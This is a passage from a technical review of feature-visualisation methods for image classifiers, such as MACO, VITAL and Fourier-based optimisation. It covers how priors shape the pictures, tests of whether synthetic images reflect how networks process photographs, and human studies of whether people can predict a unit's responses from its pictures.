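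Researchers have three main remedies. One is to penalise high frequencies, meaning brightness or colour that changes sharply between neighbouring pixels. For example, the algorithm can blur the image after each step or subtract a penalty for differences between neighbours. This removes static, but also real detail such as edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced a gentler version in 2017, which describes the image as a sum of waves and boosts the low-frequency ones during optimisation. Later work uses this Fourier method as a baseline.

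Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. Static that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves, but a recognizable shape such as an ear keeps it. Deeper networks need more and larger transformations. Fel and colleagues report that the Fourier method needed about a dozen transformations for VGG, an older network, and failed on modern networks however many they applied.

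The remaining option is to use a learned image generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic images. The algorithm searches only among images that the generator can produce. This gives much clearer pictures, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### How assumptions shape the picture

Each remedy adds a prior, an assumption about what images should look like. When the prior is a penalty, the algorithm maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one image has an activation of 12 and a penalty of 6, and another has 9 and 2. With λ = 0.5, they score 9 and 8, so the algorithm picks the first. With λ = 1, they score 6 and 7, so it picks the second. Changing λ therefore changes the picture the reader sees, even though the network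 and the concept stay the same.

A stronger prior usually makes the picture clearer, but the added clarity may come from the prior rather than the concept. Zhou and colleagues steered an image generator towards a DINOv3 concept and, at the same time, towards a written description of a great white shark. Across four pictures, the score for matching the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed markedly, while the concept's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A high activation therefore doesn't guarantee that what a reader recognises in a picture comes from the concept.

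The shark description was added deliberately, and an ordinary prior is less specific. But a generator trained on photographs could cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. If most trousers in its training photographs are worn by people, it will tend to show a person's legs in them, whether or not the concept responds to legs.

### MACO

MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization) is designed to produce natural-looking pictures with a weak prior. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).

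| Pixels | Magnitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0°, −90°, 0°, 90° |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0° for the first; the others have none |

The first three rows look different but have the same magnitudes, so an algorithm that changes only the phases can turn one into another. It can't produce the last row, which has different magnitudes.

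Fel and colleagues developed MACO after comparing the magnitudes of real photographs with those of pictures that the Fourier method made for a vision transformer, a modern type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The synthetic pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies. MACO prevents this by fixing the magnitudes:

1. The software averages the magnitudes of a large set of natural images, such as ImageNet. It does this once and reuses the result, r, for every picture.
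2. It combines r with a set of phases φ and inverts the Fourier transform to get an image, x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
3. It applies two random changes to the image. It adds noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to each pixel, then cuts out a crop that covers a quarter of the image on average and enlarges it.
4. It runs the crop through the network, measures the activation, and adjusts the phases to increase it. The magnitudes stay the same. In the published tests, the software repeated steps 2 to 4 for 256 rounds.
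5. It averages the pixel gradients from all the rounds into a transparency map, which fades out the parts of the picture that the optimisation hardly affected.

This removes the penalty weight λ and halves the number of values to optimise. Fel and colleagues justify the choice of phase by citing experiments on human vision, which they take to show that people recognise objects by phase rather than magnitude. The evidence may be less uniform, since the title of one study they cite, by Guyader and colleagues, calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process" (amplitude is another word for magnitude).

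Fixing the magnitudes still imposes a prior. Every MACO picture has the same mix of coarse and fine detail, so a picture of a concept like clear sky, which has almost no fine detail, must include some anyway. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, including to reveal a misleading feature that the network relies on.

The crops probably also encourage repetition. The network receives only about a quarter of the image in each round, so the algorithm favors images with something that activates the concept in every quarter. A reader who sees six eyes therefore shouldn't conclude that the concept is about groups of eyes. Fel and colleagues introduced the transparency map partly because repeated or unimportant elements can lead to confirmation bias.

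### Aiming the picture at a CRAFT concept

To picture a CRAFT concept, the algorithm compares an image's activations with the concept's vector instead of measuring a single unit. The result depends on how it compares them. For example, the trouser concept from earlier, (1, 0, 1), could be compared with two candidate images. One shows trousers and has activations (2, 0, 2), and the other shows trousers in a lot of snow and has activations (4, 6, 4).

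| Image | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | 4 | 1.00 |
| (4, 6, 4) | 8 | 0.69 |

The dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, is higher for the snowy image because activations outside the concept don't lower the score. Cosine similarity is higher for the plain trousers, but it doesn't measure strength, so a barely active image would get the same score of 1. The first synthetic pictures of CRAFT concepts, made before MACO, used an objective that combined the two. For the MACO pictures, Fel and colleagues describe the aim as matching the concept's direction.

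Synthetic pictures made to match a concept's direction can show differences between banks that crops can't. In the earlier example with two mixed crops, the bank of objects and the bank of scenes ranked the crops identically. However, a synthetic picture for (1, 0, 1) should contain no snow, while one for (2, 1, 2) should contain a little. The pictures would therefore help a reader see which bank the algorithm had found, but not whether it was the right one.

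### How natural the pictures are

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on three networks, using 500 pictures that each maximised the score of one ImageNet class. The plausibility score is the distance between a picture and the nearest real images of its class, measured in the network's activations. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the synthetic pictures as a group with real images. Lower is better for both scores. Transferability is the percentage of pictures that other classifiers assign to the intended class, and the table gives the range over six classifiers.

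| Network | Method | Plausibility | FID | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | MACO | 1473 | 230.7 | 64–96% |
| FlexiViT | Fourier | 1815 | 250.3 | 25–61% |
| ViT | MACO | 1097 | 241.7 | 48–84% |
| ViT | Fourier | 1817 | 257.8 | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | MACO | 1248 | 312.7 | 82–97% |
| ResNetV2 | Fourier | 1837 | 318.2 | 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, though its lead in FID was small, especially on ResNetV2. These scores apply only to pictures of whole classes. A concept such as "creased fabric" has no labelled set of real images to compare with, so the results support MACO's pictures of CRAFT concepts only indirectly.

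Fel and colleagues also removed MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT, and recorded how high a class score the pictures reached.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
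| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The most natural MACO pictures reached less than half the class score of the least natural ones. Some of the difference surely came from static that nobody could interpret, but some may have come from patterns that the network responds to and that photographs rarely contain. A reader would want to know about those patterns.

The fixed magnitudes also seem to do little by themselves. Without the crops and noise, MACO's FID was slightly worse than the plain Fourier method's (324.5 against 312.5), and its plausibility was only slightly better. Adding the crops improved FID the most. MACO's advantage therefore depends on combining the fixed magnitudes with the crops and noise, which helped MACO more than they helped the Fourier method.

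### Newer methods

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a synthetic image activate the network as real images do, instead of maximising activations. The method uses a set of reference images, typically 50, and records the activations of many units at every position. It sorts each unit's activations in the synthetic image and in the references, and reduces the difference between values of the same rank. Suppose a unit has activations of 7, 8, 9 and 9 at four positions in the synthetic image, and 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the reference. The mean squared difference is (7² + 7² + 7² + 0²)/4 = 36.75. The algorithm reduces this difference by keeping one strong activation and weakening the others, which discourages repeated patterns.

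For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target unit. Grass often appears behind a bird's beak, so the two often activate the network together, but grass should have little relevance to a unit that detects beaks.

VITAL's class pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, assigned 66.6% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet50 to the right class, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. The ResNet50 itself recognised 99.9% of VITAL's pictures but only 29.4% of MACO's. That 29.4% is much lower than in MACO's published transferability test, where six other networks recognised 82–97% of its pictures for a ResNetV2. The two tests used different versions of the network, image sizes and optimisers, so MACO's quality seems to depend heavily on its settings.

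Görgün and colleagues also repeated the FID comparison on five networks. MACO scored better than the Fourier method on four of them when a ResNet50 supplied the features, but on only two when each network supplied its own. For 90 units inside a ResNet50, they also compared MACO's pictures with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. The AUC was 0.26, which means that a random MACO picture activated a unit more strongly than a random one of these real images only about a quarter of the time. MACO's pictures of such units may therefore not be the clearest or strongest examples available.

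The drawback of VITAL's improvement is that, for inner units and CRAFT concepts, its reference images are the same kind of top-activating crops that a reader would see as exemplars. If snow appears in most crops of the trouser concept, the references contain snow too, and only the relevance weighting can keep it out of the picture. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter for class pictures by adding 20 images from other classes. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3% and FID nearly doubled. ResNet50, the network being explained, still recognised 99.9%, so its response alone would not have shown that the references had changed the pictures.

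Newer methods also deal with units that respond to unrelated things. MACO's picture for one ResNet50 channel mixed what Görgün and colleagues describe as a burrito and a dog's body. They separated the two by clustering the image crops that activated the channel most strongly and making a VITAL picture for each cluster. A reader of the mixed picture might have settled on whichever of the two they noticed first.

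Zhou and colleagues returned to learned generators with EnergyDPS, which uses a diffusion model. This kind of generator turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time, and EnergyDPS nudges the image towards a higher activation at each step. Four people rated how clearly pictures of 100 DINOv3 concepts showed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings averaged 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, which steers a generator through text prompts. The paper's summary gives slightly different means, which match the ratings of only three of the four people. One person's average ratings for EnergyDPS and MACO were close, at 2.90 and 2.77, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02.

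These ratings measure clarity, and a generator trained on photographs should produce clear pictures even if it adds things the concept doesn't respond to. Replacing the generator with one trained only on faces lowered one automatic quality score from 0.58 to 0.48 and left another almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues say that explanations depend on the generator, and that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

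Other recent work builds on the same technique. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to concepts inside diffusion models, starting from an image already steered towards the concept. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the units behind a prediction, as a step towards explaining the prediction in writing. Errors in the picture could carry over into the text, where readers would find them harder to notice.

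### The Lens website

Fel and colleagues built a public website called Lens to present CRAFT concepts with MACO pictures. It covers a ResNet50 and has a page for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. According to the LENS Project's *LENS Method*, the concepts come from the last layer, where their link to the class score is linear, and an importance of 30% means that a concept contributes 30% of the total class score over the images analyzed.

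A class page opens with the synthetic pictures in order of importance. The reader can click on a picture or scroll down to see the crops that best match the concept. Similar concepts from other classes appear further down, and they may help explain why the network confuses two classes.

Fel and colleagues argue that showing a concept in two ways side by side reduces confirmation bias, but they did not test this. Their study with volunteers compared MACO with the Fourier method and with no pictures, for whole classes, and never combined synthetic pictures with crops. The argument therefore depends on the two kinds of picture going wrong for different reasons, and on readers reconsidering when the pictures conflict.

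### Do the two views fail independently?

Suppose crops mislead readers about 20% of concepts, and synthetic pictures also mislead them about 20%. If the errors are independent, both mislead on only 4% of concepts, so a reader who compares them has a good chance of noticing a problem. If every error has a shared cause, both mislead on the same 20%, and the extra picture makes readers more confident but no more accurate.

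Crops and MACO pictures have some different weaknesses. Crops include whatever tends to appear alongside the concept, such as snow around trousers. MACO doesn't use crops and adds snow only if snow helps the objective or the constraints favour it, but it creates repetitions and odd colours that real crops don't have. If the crops suggest "trousers in snow" and the MACO picture shows only folds of fabric, the difference is useful evidence that the snow may not be part of the concept.

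But both kinds of picture start from the same vector. If CRAFT has merged trousers and tents into one direction, or found one of several equally good concept banks, both will illustrate that direction faithfully. Their agreement supports a description of the direction, but it can't show that the direction is a sensible unit of what the network has learned. Some critics also doubt that synthetic pictures reflect how a network handles real photographs. If they're right, a disagreement between the pictures might not mean that the reader's name for the concept is wrong.

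Methods that make clearer pictures tend to give less independent evidence for a concept's name. A generator trained on photographs has learned many of the same associations that make crops ambiguous, such as skiers with snow. VITAL takes its references for a CRAFT concept directly from the crops and makes its pictures resemble them, so the resemblance is weak evidence for a name. The same problem affects part of a study in which 58 people rated how well pictures of inner units matched the crops that activated those units. VITAL did better than MACO, but it had used such crops to make its pictures.

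### Will a reader let one view overrule the other?

A synthetic picture can correct a concept's name only if some pictures would make the reader reject that name. A reader who has already seen crops of padded trousers might accept almost any picture of folded fabric as "ski pants". If the reader would accept 95% of synthetic pictures when the concept is ski pants, and also 95% when it is padded fabric of any kind, the likelihood ratio is 1. Accepting the picture then provides no evidence for the name, although the reader may feel that it does.

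This seems to be a danger with MACO, because its pictures are often ambiguous. In the same study of 58 people, participants described class pictures in their own words, without seeing the class name or example crops. Their descriptions were much closer to the true class for VITAL than for MACO. Other parts of the study did provide a name or crops, and Görgün and colleagues warn that a name gives away what the picture should show and that crops encourage people to look for a visual match. Lens readers are in a similar position once they open the crops. They will probably get a name from the clear photographs, and can then easily interpret the strange picture beside them to fit it.

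Labels make this worse. Serre Lab's *LeafLineage*, which uses the same format for a classifier of 142 leaf classes, labels one plant family's concepts "Stem", "Leaf Blade + Midrib" and "Leaf Blade". Anyone who reads "Stem" first will look for a stem in both kinds of picture.

The second view would be more likely to change someone's mind if the two were kept separate. One person could describe the crops and another the synthetic picture, without seeing each other's answers. If they wrote "ski pants" and "blue folds", the concept's name would still be uncertain. If both wrote "ski pants", the name would be more credible, but it could still be too broad, because neither kind of picture shows ski pants that don't activate the concept.

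## Whether a synthetic picture reflects how the network handles real images

A synthetic picture can correct a name based on crops only if the network processes the picture much as it processes photographs, and a high activation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a late unit adds the outputs of two earlier units, one for fur and one for a fine purple grid that no photograph contains. Cat photographs activate the late unit through fur, but an algorithm that maximises its activation may use the grid. The picture would then show a pattern that the unit does respond to but that plays no part in how the network recognises cats.

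### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) propose a check. If a synthetic picture explains how a network handles cats, it should activate the intermediate layers much as cat photographs do. They ran the check on Inception-V1, an older image classifier, using units in its last layer because each stands for one known class. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures of each with the method Olah and colleagues introduced in 2017.

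One test used the rank correlation, at each layer, between the activations for a synthetic picture and those for a photograph of the same class. The correlation is 1 if the layer's activations have the same order from weakest to strongest for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The results were then rescaled so that the average for two photographs of the same class became 1 and the average for photographs of different classes became 0. For example, if these averages are 0.30 and 0.10 and the synthetic pictures' correlation is 0.12, their score is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

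The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic picture of a cat was about as similar to a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

The rise in scores in the late layers is unsurprising, since the algorithm maximises a unit in the last layer. Low scores in the earliest layers may not matter much, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its fine detail. Low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because Olah and colleagues had described units there as responding to parts of objects, so a good cat picture should activate the units for ears and paws.

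The check may exaggerate the difference, though, because it compares activations position by position. If an ear unit gives 5 on the left and 0 on the right for one image, and the reverse for another, the correlation is −1 even though both images contain an ear. Photographs of the same class also vary in layout, so the scale already accounts for some of this effect. But photographers usually put the subject near the middle, while these synthetic pictures often repeat fragments across the whole frame. Averaging each unit over all positions first, as CRAFT does, would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

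A reviewer asked whether the pictures fail only because they are unlike the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than the synthetic pictures were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the result. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic pictures may just be much further from the training data than NINCO is, but that would hardly make them a better guide to how the network handles photographs.

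### What a pass would mean

Geirhos and colleagues consider the check necessary but not sufficient. They imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, and a reader would probably label the unit "cow".

Real photographs pass the check automatically, so synthetic pictures score higher if they resemble photographs, even in their irrelevant surroundings. This conflicts with one of the main arguments for synthetic pictures, made by Olah and colleagues, that optimisation separates what causes a unit's activation from what accompanies the cause. If so, a synthetic picture of a beak should differ from photographs of birds, because it need not activate the units for grass and sky. This plausibly explains a score somewhat below 1, but it is a less convincing explanation for a score near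 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects, where the beak itself should produce some similarity.

### What the highest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also make a mathematical argument that applies to any method that searches for the most activating image, however natural that image looks. They ask whether a reader who knows the images with the highest and lowest activation, and both activation values, can predict the activation for any other image.

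For example, we could score images from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble padded trousers. For an image with score x, unit A's activation is x¹⁰ and unit B's is 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰.

| Resemblance to padded trousers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 |

The two units reach their highest and lowest values at the same images, so their synthetic pictures are identical, but their values differ for all the images in between. Unit A responds to little besides padded trousers, while unit B responds to almost anything that slightly resembles them. The name "padded trousers" therefore suits A but is much too narrow for B.

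A reader who ignores the pictures can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest values, which here means guessing 0.5 and being wrong by at most 0.5. The theorem shows that, for many kinds of function, no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. In the example, any single prediction for the image at 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the two units, so the reader can't tell whether the activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

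Geirhos and colleagues then ask how much someone would need to know about a unit beforehand for its pictures to allow reliable predictions.

| What the reader already knows about the unit | Can the pictures guarantee a close prediction? | Can they show whether the activation is nearer the highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| The network learned by minimising its average error | No | No |
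| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never bends downwards | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with a single input | Yes | Yes |
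| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Even for a unit as simple as a weighted sum of several inputs, a synthetic picture is not enough to tell how the unit responds to other images. Take an image with two pixels whose brightnesses, a and b, range from 0 to 1. Unit C computes 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b), and unit D computes 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b). The picture that activates both units most strongly has a bright first pixel and a dark second one. But if both pixels are bright, C gives 0.9 and D gives 0.1. The picture contains everything that raises the activation but doesn't show how much each part matters. Similarly, a picture of trousers in snow could belong to a unit that responds mainly to the trousers or mainly to the snow.

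A penalty on strong pixels could help here, because the algorithm would then change the first pixel much more for C and the second much more for D. Geirhos and colleagues mention that such constraints could make affine units predictable, but units deep inside an image classifier are rarely affine.

### From the worst case to trained networks

For any method of interpreting the pictures, and almost any unit, the theorem shows that the method fails for some function of the same kind with the same pictures. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that training often produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how likely this is, because it depends on the training data and the learning algorithm.

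People can get useful information from the pictures of at least some trained units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants who had seen synthetic pictures chose the more activating of two photographs 82% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows a reader to be right about particular units. The task was also easier because one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. A reader would pass such a test on either unit A or unit B, but could still be badly wrong about images with activations in between.

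We can therefore learn little from the theorem about how often readers are wrong, but it identifies the evidence they lack. Geirhos and colleagues point out that adding the five or ten most activating photographs doesn't solve the problem, because two units can respond the same way to all of those and differently to other images. One image from the middle of the scale would distinguish A from B, which is a good reason to show images from the whole range of activations, as Zhou and colleagues did with the tennis-ball concept.

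Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people find simpler units easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the direction of optimisation turned between steps. Units with smaller turns at the start of optimisation tended to be easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). The distance of the optimisation path from a straight line had almost no correlation with ease of interpretation (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it supports the theorem only loosely, since even a perfectly linear unit with several inputs gets a "no" in the table.

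### Starting from a photograph

One response to the failed check is to change how the algorithm makes the pictures. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. To keep the result close to the original, the algorithm subtracts a penalty, λ times the distance between the two images' activations at an early layer.

The researchers ran a version of Geirhos and colleagues' check on Inception-V1, using 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. Conventional synthetic pictures again did badly. But the exaggerated photographs correlated more strongly, on average, with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another. The comparison excluded the photograph each picture was made from.

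This shows that an optimised picture can pass, but the method makes passing much easier. An unaltered photograph would score about 1, and the penalty keeps the picture's activations in an early layer close to the photograph's. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the pictures became more like ordinary feature visualisations and their scores fell.

The scores above 1 have a plausible explanation too. Suppose photographs of a class share a common pattern and each adds unrelated variation. If two photographs have a correlation of 0.25, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the common pattern alone. Exaggerating the class's features may bring a photograph closer to that pattern, so a score above 1 needn't mean the picture is more natural than a photograph.

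Pictures that begin as photographs can also mislead. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although "school bus" was among the classes that the iguana suppressed most. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend showing the changes only where an attribution map indicates that the feature was present in the original. With that precaution, the method may help explain particular errors. For example, when the network classified a barber shop as a truck, the exaggerated version suggested that the network had treated a wrinkled curtain as the truck's side.

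### MACO, VITAL and concept vectors

Geirhos and colleagues tested an older method on whole classes, so their result doesn't directly apply to MACO's pictures of CRAFT concepts. *Feature Accentuation* tried MACO's fixed magnitudes but compared the results only by eye, finding them slightly noisier and lower in contrast. It seems to be an open question whether ordinary MACO pictures would pass such a test.

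MACO's fixed magnitudes rule out some unnatural images but leave many others, since an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise. *Sparks of Explainability* therefore overstates the constraint when it describes it as ensuring that MACO's pictures lie in the space of natural images. Fel and colleagues did find that MACO's pictures were closer to real images than the Fourier method's, measured by distance in the network's activations, which gives some reason to expect a better score. But the comparison didn't include distances between pairs of photographs as a baseline, so it can't show whether MACO's pictures are close enough.

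Two examples from Görgün and colleagues suggest that a ResNet50 can classify MACO's pictures quite differently from photographs. For tiger photographs, the network's top two classes were "tiger" (86%) and "tiger cat" (14%). For MACO's tiger, they were "tiger" (58%) and "apiary", a place for keeping bees (16%). The network classified MACO's Maltese dog as a "silky terrier" (41%) or a "coral reef" (20%), although it recognised photographs of the breed with 98% confidence. These figures describe only the network's output, and two classes are too few to generalise from.

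Görgün and colleagues also plotted synthetic pictures and photographs of five dog breeds by their activations just before the output. Pictures from Fourier-based methods, such as MACO, clustered together, away from all the photographs. Only VITAL's pictures consistently fell in the middle of the correct breeds. Pictures from DeepInversion, which also matches activation statistics, landed among the correct breeds too, though the researchers struggled to recognise a dog in them. A picture can therefore produce late-layer activations similar to those of photographs even when people can't easily tell what it shows.

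VITAL would have an advantage in Geirhos and colleagues' check because it adjusts its pictures to match the activations of real images at several layers. A fairer test would match only the first and last blocks of a ResNet50, which Görgün and colleagues found was enough to produce good pictures, and then compare the pictures' activations in the middle blocks with those of photographs. The method wouldn't have forced any similarity in those blocks.

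MACO pictures a CRAFT concept by matching the direction of its vector, but an image can match a direction in more than one way. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a white canvas and makes sparse changes until a network represents the image much as it represents a target photograph. Gradually blending the two images often made the similarity drop sharply before it recovered. The similarity should have stayed high if the nearly blank image were a faint version of the photograph, so the drop suggests that the two images produce similar representations in different ways. MACO's fixed magnitudes rule out nearly blank pictures, but they don't guarantee that a picture matches the concept in the way a photograph does.

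Researchers could adapt the check to CRAFT by comparing a concept's picture with its strongest crops in the layers before the concept's own. Crops of other concepts from the same class could set the zero point. A high score could still mislead, because crops of trousers may look alike partly because of the snow around them.

### Exploration, not confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. For example, an engineer who sees only folds of fabric in a MACO picture might suspect that the label "ski pants" is too narrow, and can then test that idea on photographs.

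*Probing the Probes* (2025) comes close to using synthetic pictures as confirmation that concept activation vectors match their intended concepts. The paper uses the 2017 method to visualize the vectors for six concepts, including "pool table", "boat" and "horse". It reports that the pictures show exaggerated features highly related to the intended concepts, and takes this to suggest a degree of alignment. But this judgement was made by eye, with the name of each concept already known, and the comparison does not show that the network processes the synthetic picture of a horse as it would a photograph of one.

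People who control a model or a concept's example images can manipulate the pictures and concept scores that others rely on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider feature visualisations unreliable for outside auditors, such as regulators.

They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run their check, and recommend always combining synthetic pictures with other evidence, such as real images. Defenders can easily accept the second recommendation, because Olah and colleagues never claimed that feature visualisation was sufficient by itself. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) objects that synthetic pictures can't establish whether what they show drives a model's behaviour. A set of strong crops from real images can't establish this either.

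*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* adds evidence from changing what the model does. For each feature of an image generator, the researchers compare synthetic pictures and dataset examples with the images the generator produces when they strengthen that feature. If strengthening a supposed "trousers" feature added snow to the generated images, the name would be in doubt even if every picture of the feature showed trousers. The researchers still judge the match by eye.

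## Whether people can predict a unit's response from its pictures

A synthetic picture that a network processes differently from photographs may still help people understand a unit. Researchers test this by showing people pictures of what a unit responds to and asking them to predict its response to new images. If they do no better than a group that saw no pictures, they learned nothing useful about the unit from the pictures, however clear they seemed.

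### Choosing between two photographs

Most of these studies use a forced choice. The participant sees reference pictures for one unit and two new images, called query images, and has to say which query image activates the unit more. Guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers know the right answer from running the network on both images, so nobody has to judge whether an interpretation sounds reasonable.

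Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used this design in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test units in the middle layers of Inception-V1. Each trial showed nine reference pictures that activated the unit strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two photographs from opposite ends of its activation range. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs as references. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references.

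The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many references people saw.

| References | Real photographs | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating picture | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures | 91% | 72% |

Adding the weakly activating pictures tended to help, and three participants said these were important to their decisions. Such pictures show some of what doesn't activate the unit, which a set of exemplars leaves out. But they come from the low end of the activation range, so they would rarely reveal that an interpretation is slightly too broad.

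The 13 participants without expertise did about as well as the 10 experts. Units that the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones. This eases the worry that published examples make the method look better than it is, although the experiment included only nine hand-picked units and could have missed a moderate difference.

The real photographs had an advantage because the references and the correct answer came from the same end of the unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people want to know how networks handle them. This is a good defence of the task as a measure of prediction, but it doesn't show that people identified what activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to padded trousers, and its strongest photographs also contain snow. A participant can match the snow in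 the references to the snow in the correct query image without thinking about the trousers. A synthetic picture of trousers alone offers fewer such cues, so participants could score lower with it but name the unit more accurately.

Some comments in the paper fit this concern. Four participants said that their first gut feeling about the synthetic pictures was more reliable. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right image, and could not explain how they had done it.

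### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made it harder for participants to succeed just by matching the general scene. The two query images are copies of one photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a square patch in a different place. Software tries every position and keeps the two where the patch lowers the unit's activation most and least. The participant is asked to choose the copy that activates the unit more. For the trouser unit, one patch would cover the trousers and the other perhaps some snow, so a person who thought the unit responded to snow would choose wrongly.

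The researchers tested 18 units of Inception-V1 on five groups of 50 people recruited online. Four groups saw nine reference pictures each:

- synthetic pictures;
- real photographs;
- five real photographs and four synthetic pictures;
- real photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most.

The fifth group saw no reference pictures and chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 67% for the group that saw synthetic pictures and 66% to 67% for the other three. Only the differences from the no-picture group were statistically significant. Over 18 trials, the groups that saw pictures got about one more answer right than the group that didn't.

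People without pictures did better than 50% because they could guess which part of a photograph mattered. Always keeping the main object visible would have scored 63%, and so would always covering the patch with the least variation. People with pictures therefore beat these simple rules by only about four percentage points. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two researchers who designed the task scored only one to six points higher than the other participants.

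In this experiment, people who saw both synthetic pictures and photographs predicted no better than people who saw only one kind. This is some evidence against the claim behind the Lens website, that showing synthetic pictures beside real crops helps readers. However, the test differed from Lens in that it used the 2017 visualisation method and inner units, and the synthetic pictures replaced some of the photographs instead of adding to them. It also measured predictions, so seeing both kinds might still have made people less sure of a wrong name.

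Even the blurred photographs, which marked the most important area, did not raise the score. The square patches may be partly responsible. A patch that hides trousers also hides some of the snow around them, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit about equally. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often two participants made the same choices. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest average was 0.40. Participants who saw synthetic reference pictures agreed relatively little with one another, which suggests that they interpreted the same pictures differently.

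### Larger networks and less extreme images

Inception-V1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each could specialise in one thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by giving people the same choice between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights, and the researchers compared training on about a million images with training on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

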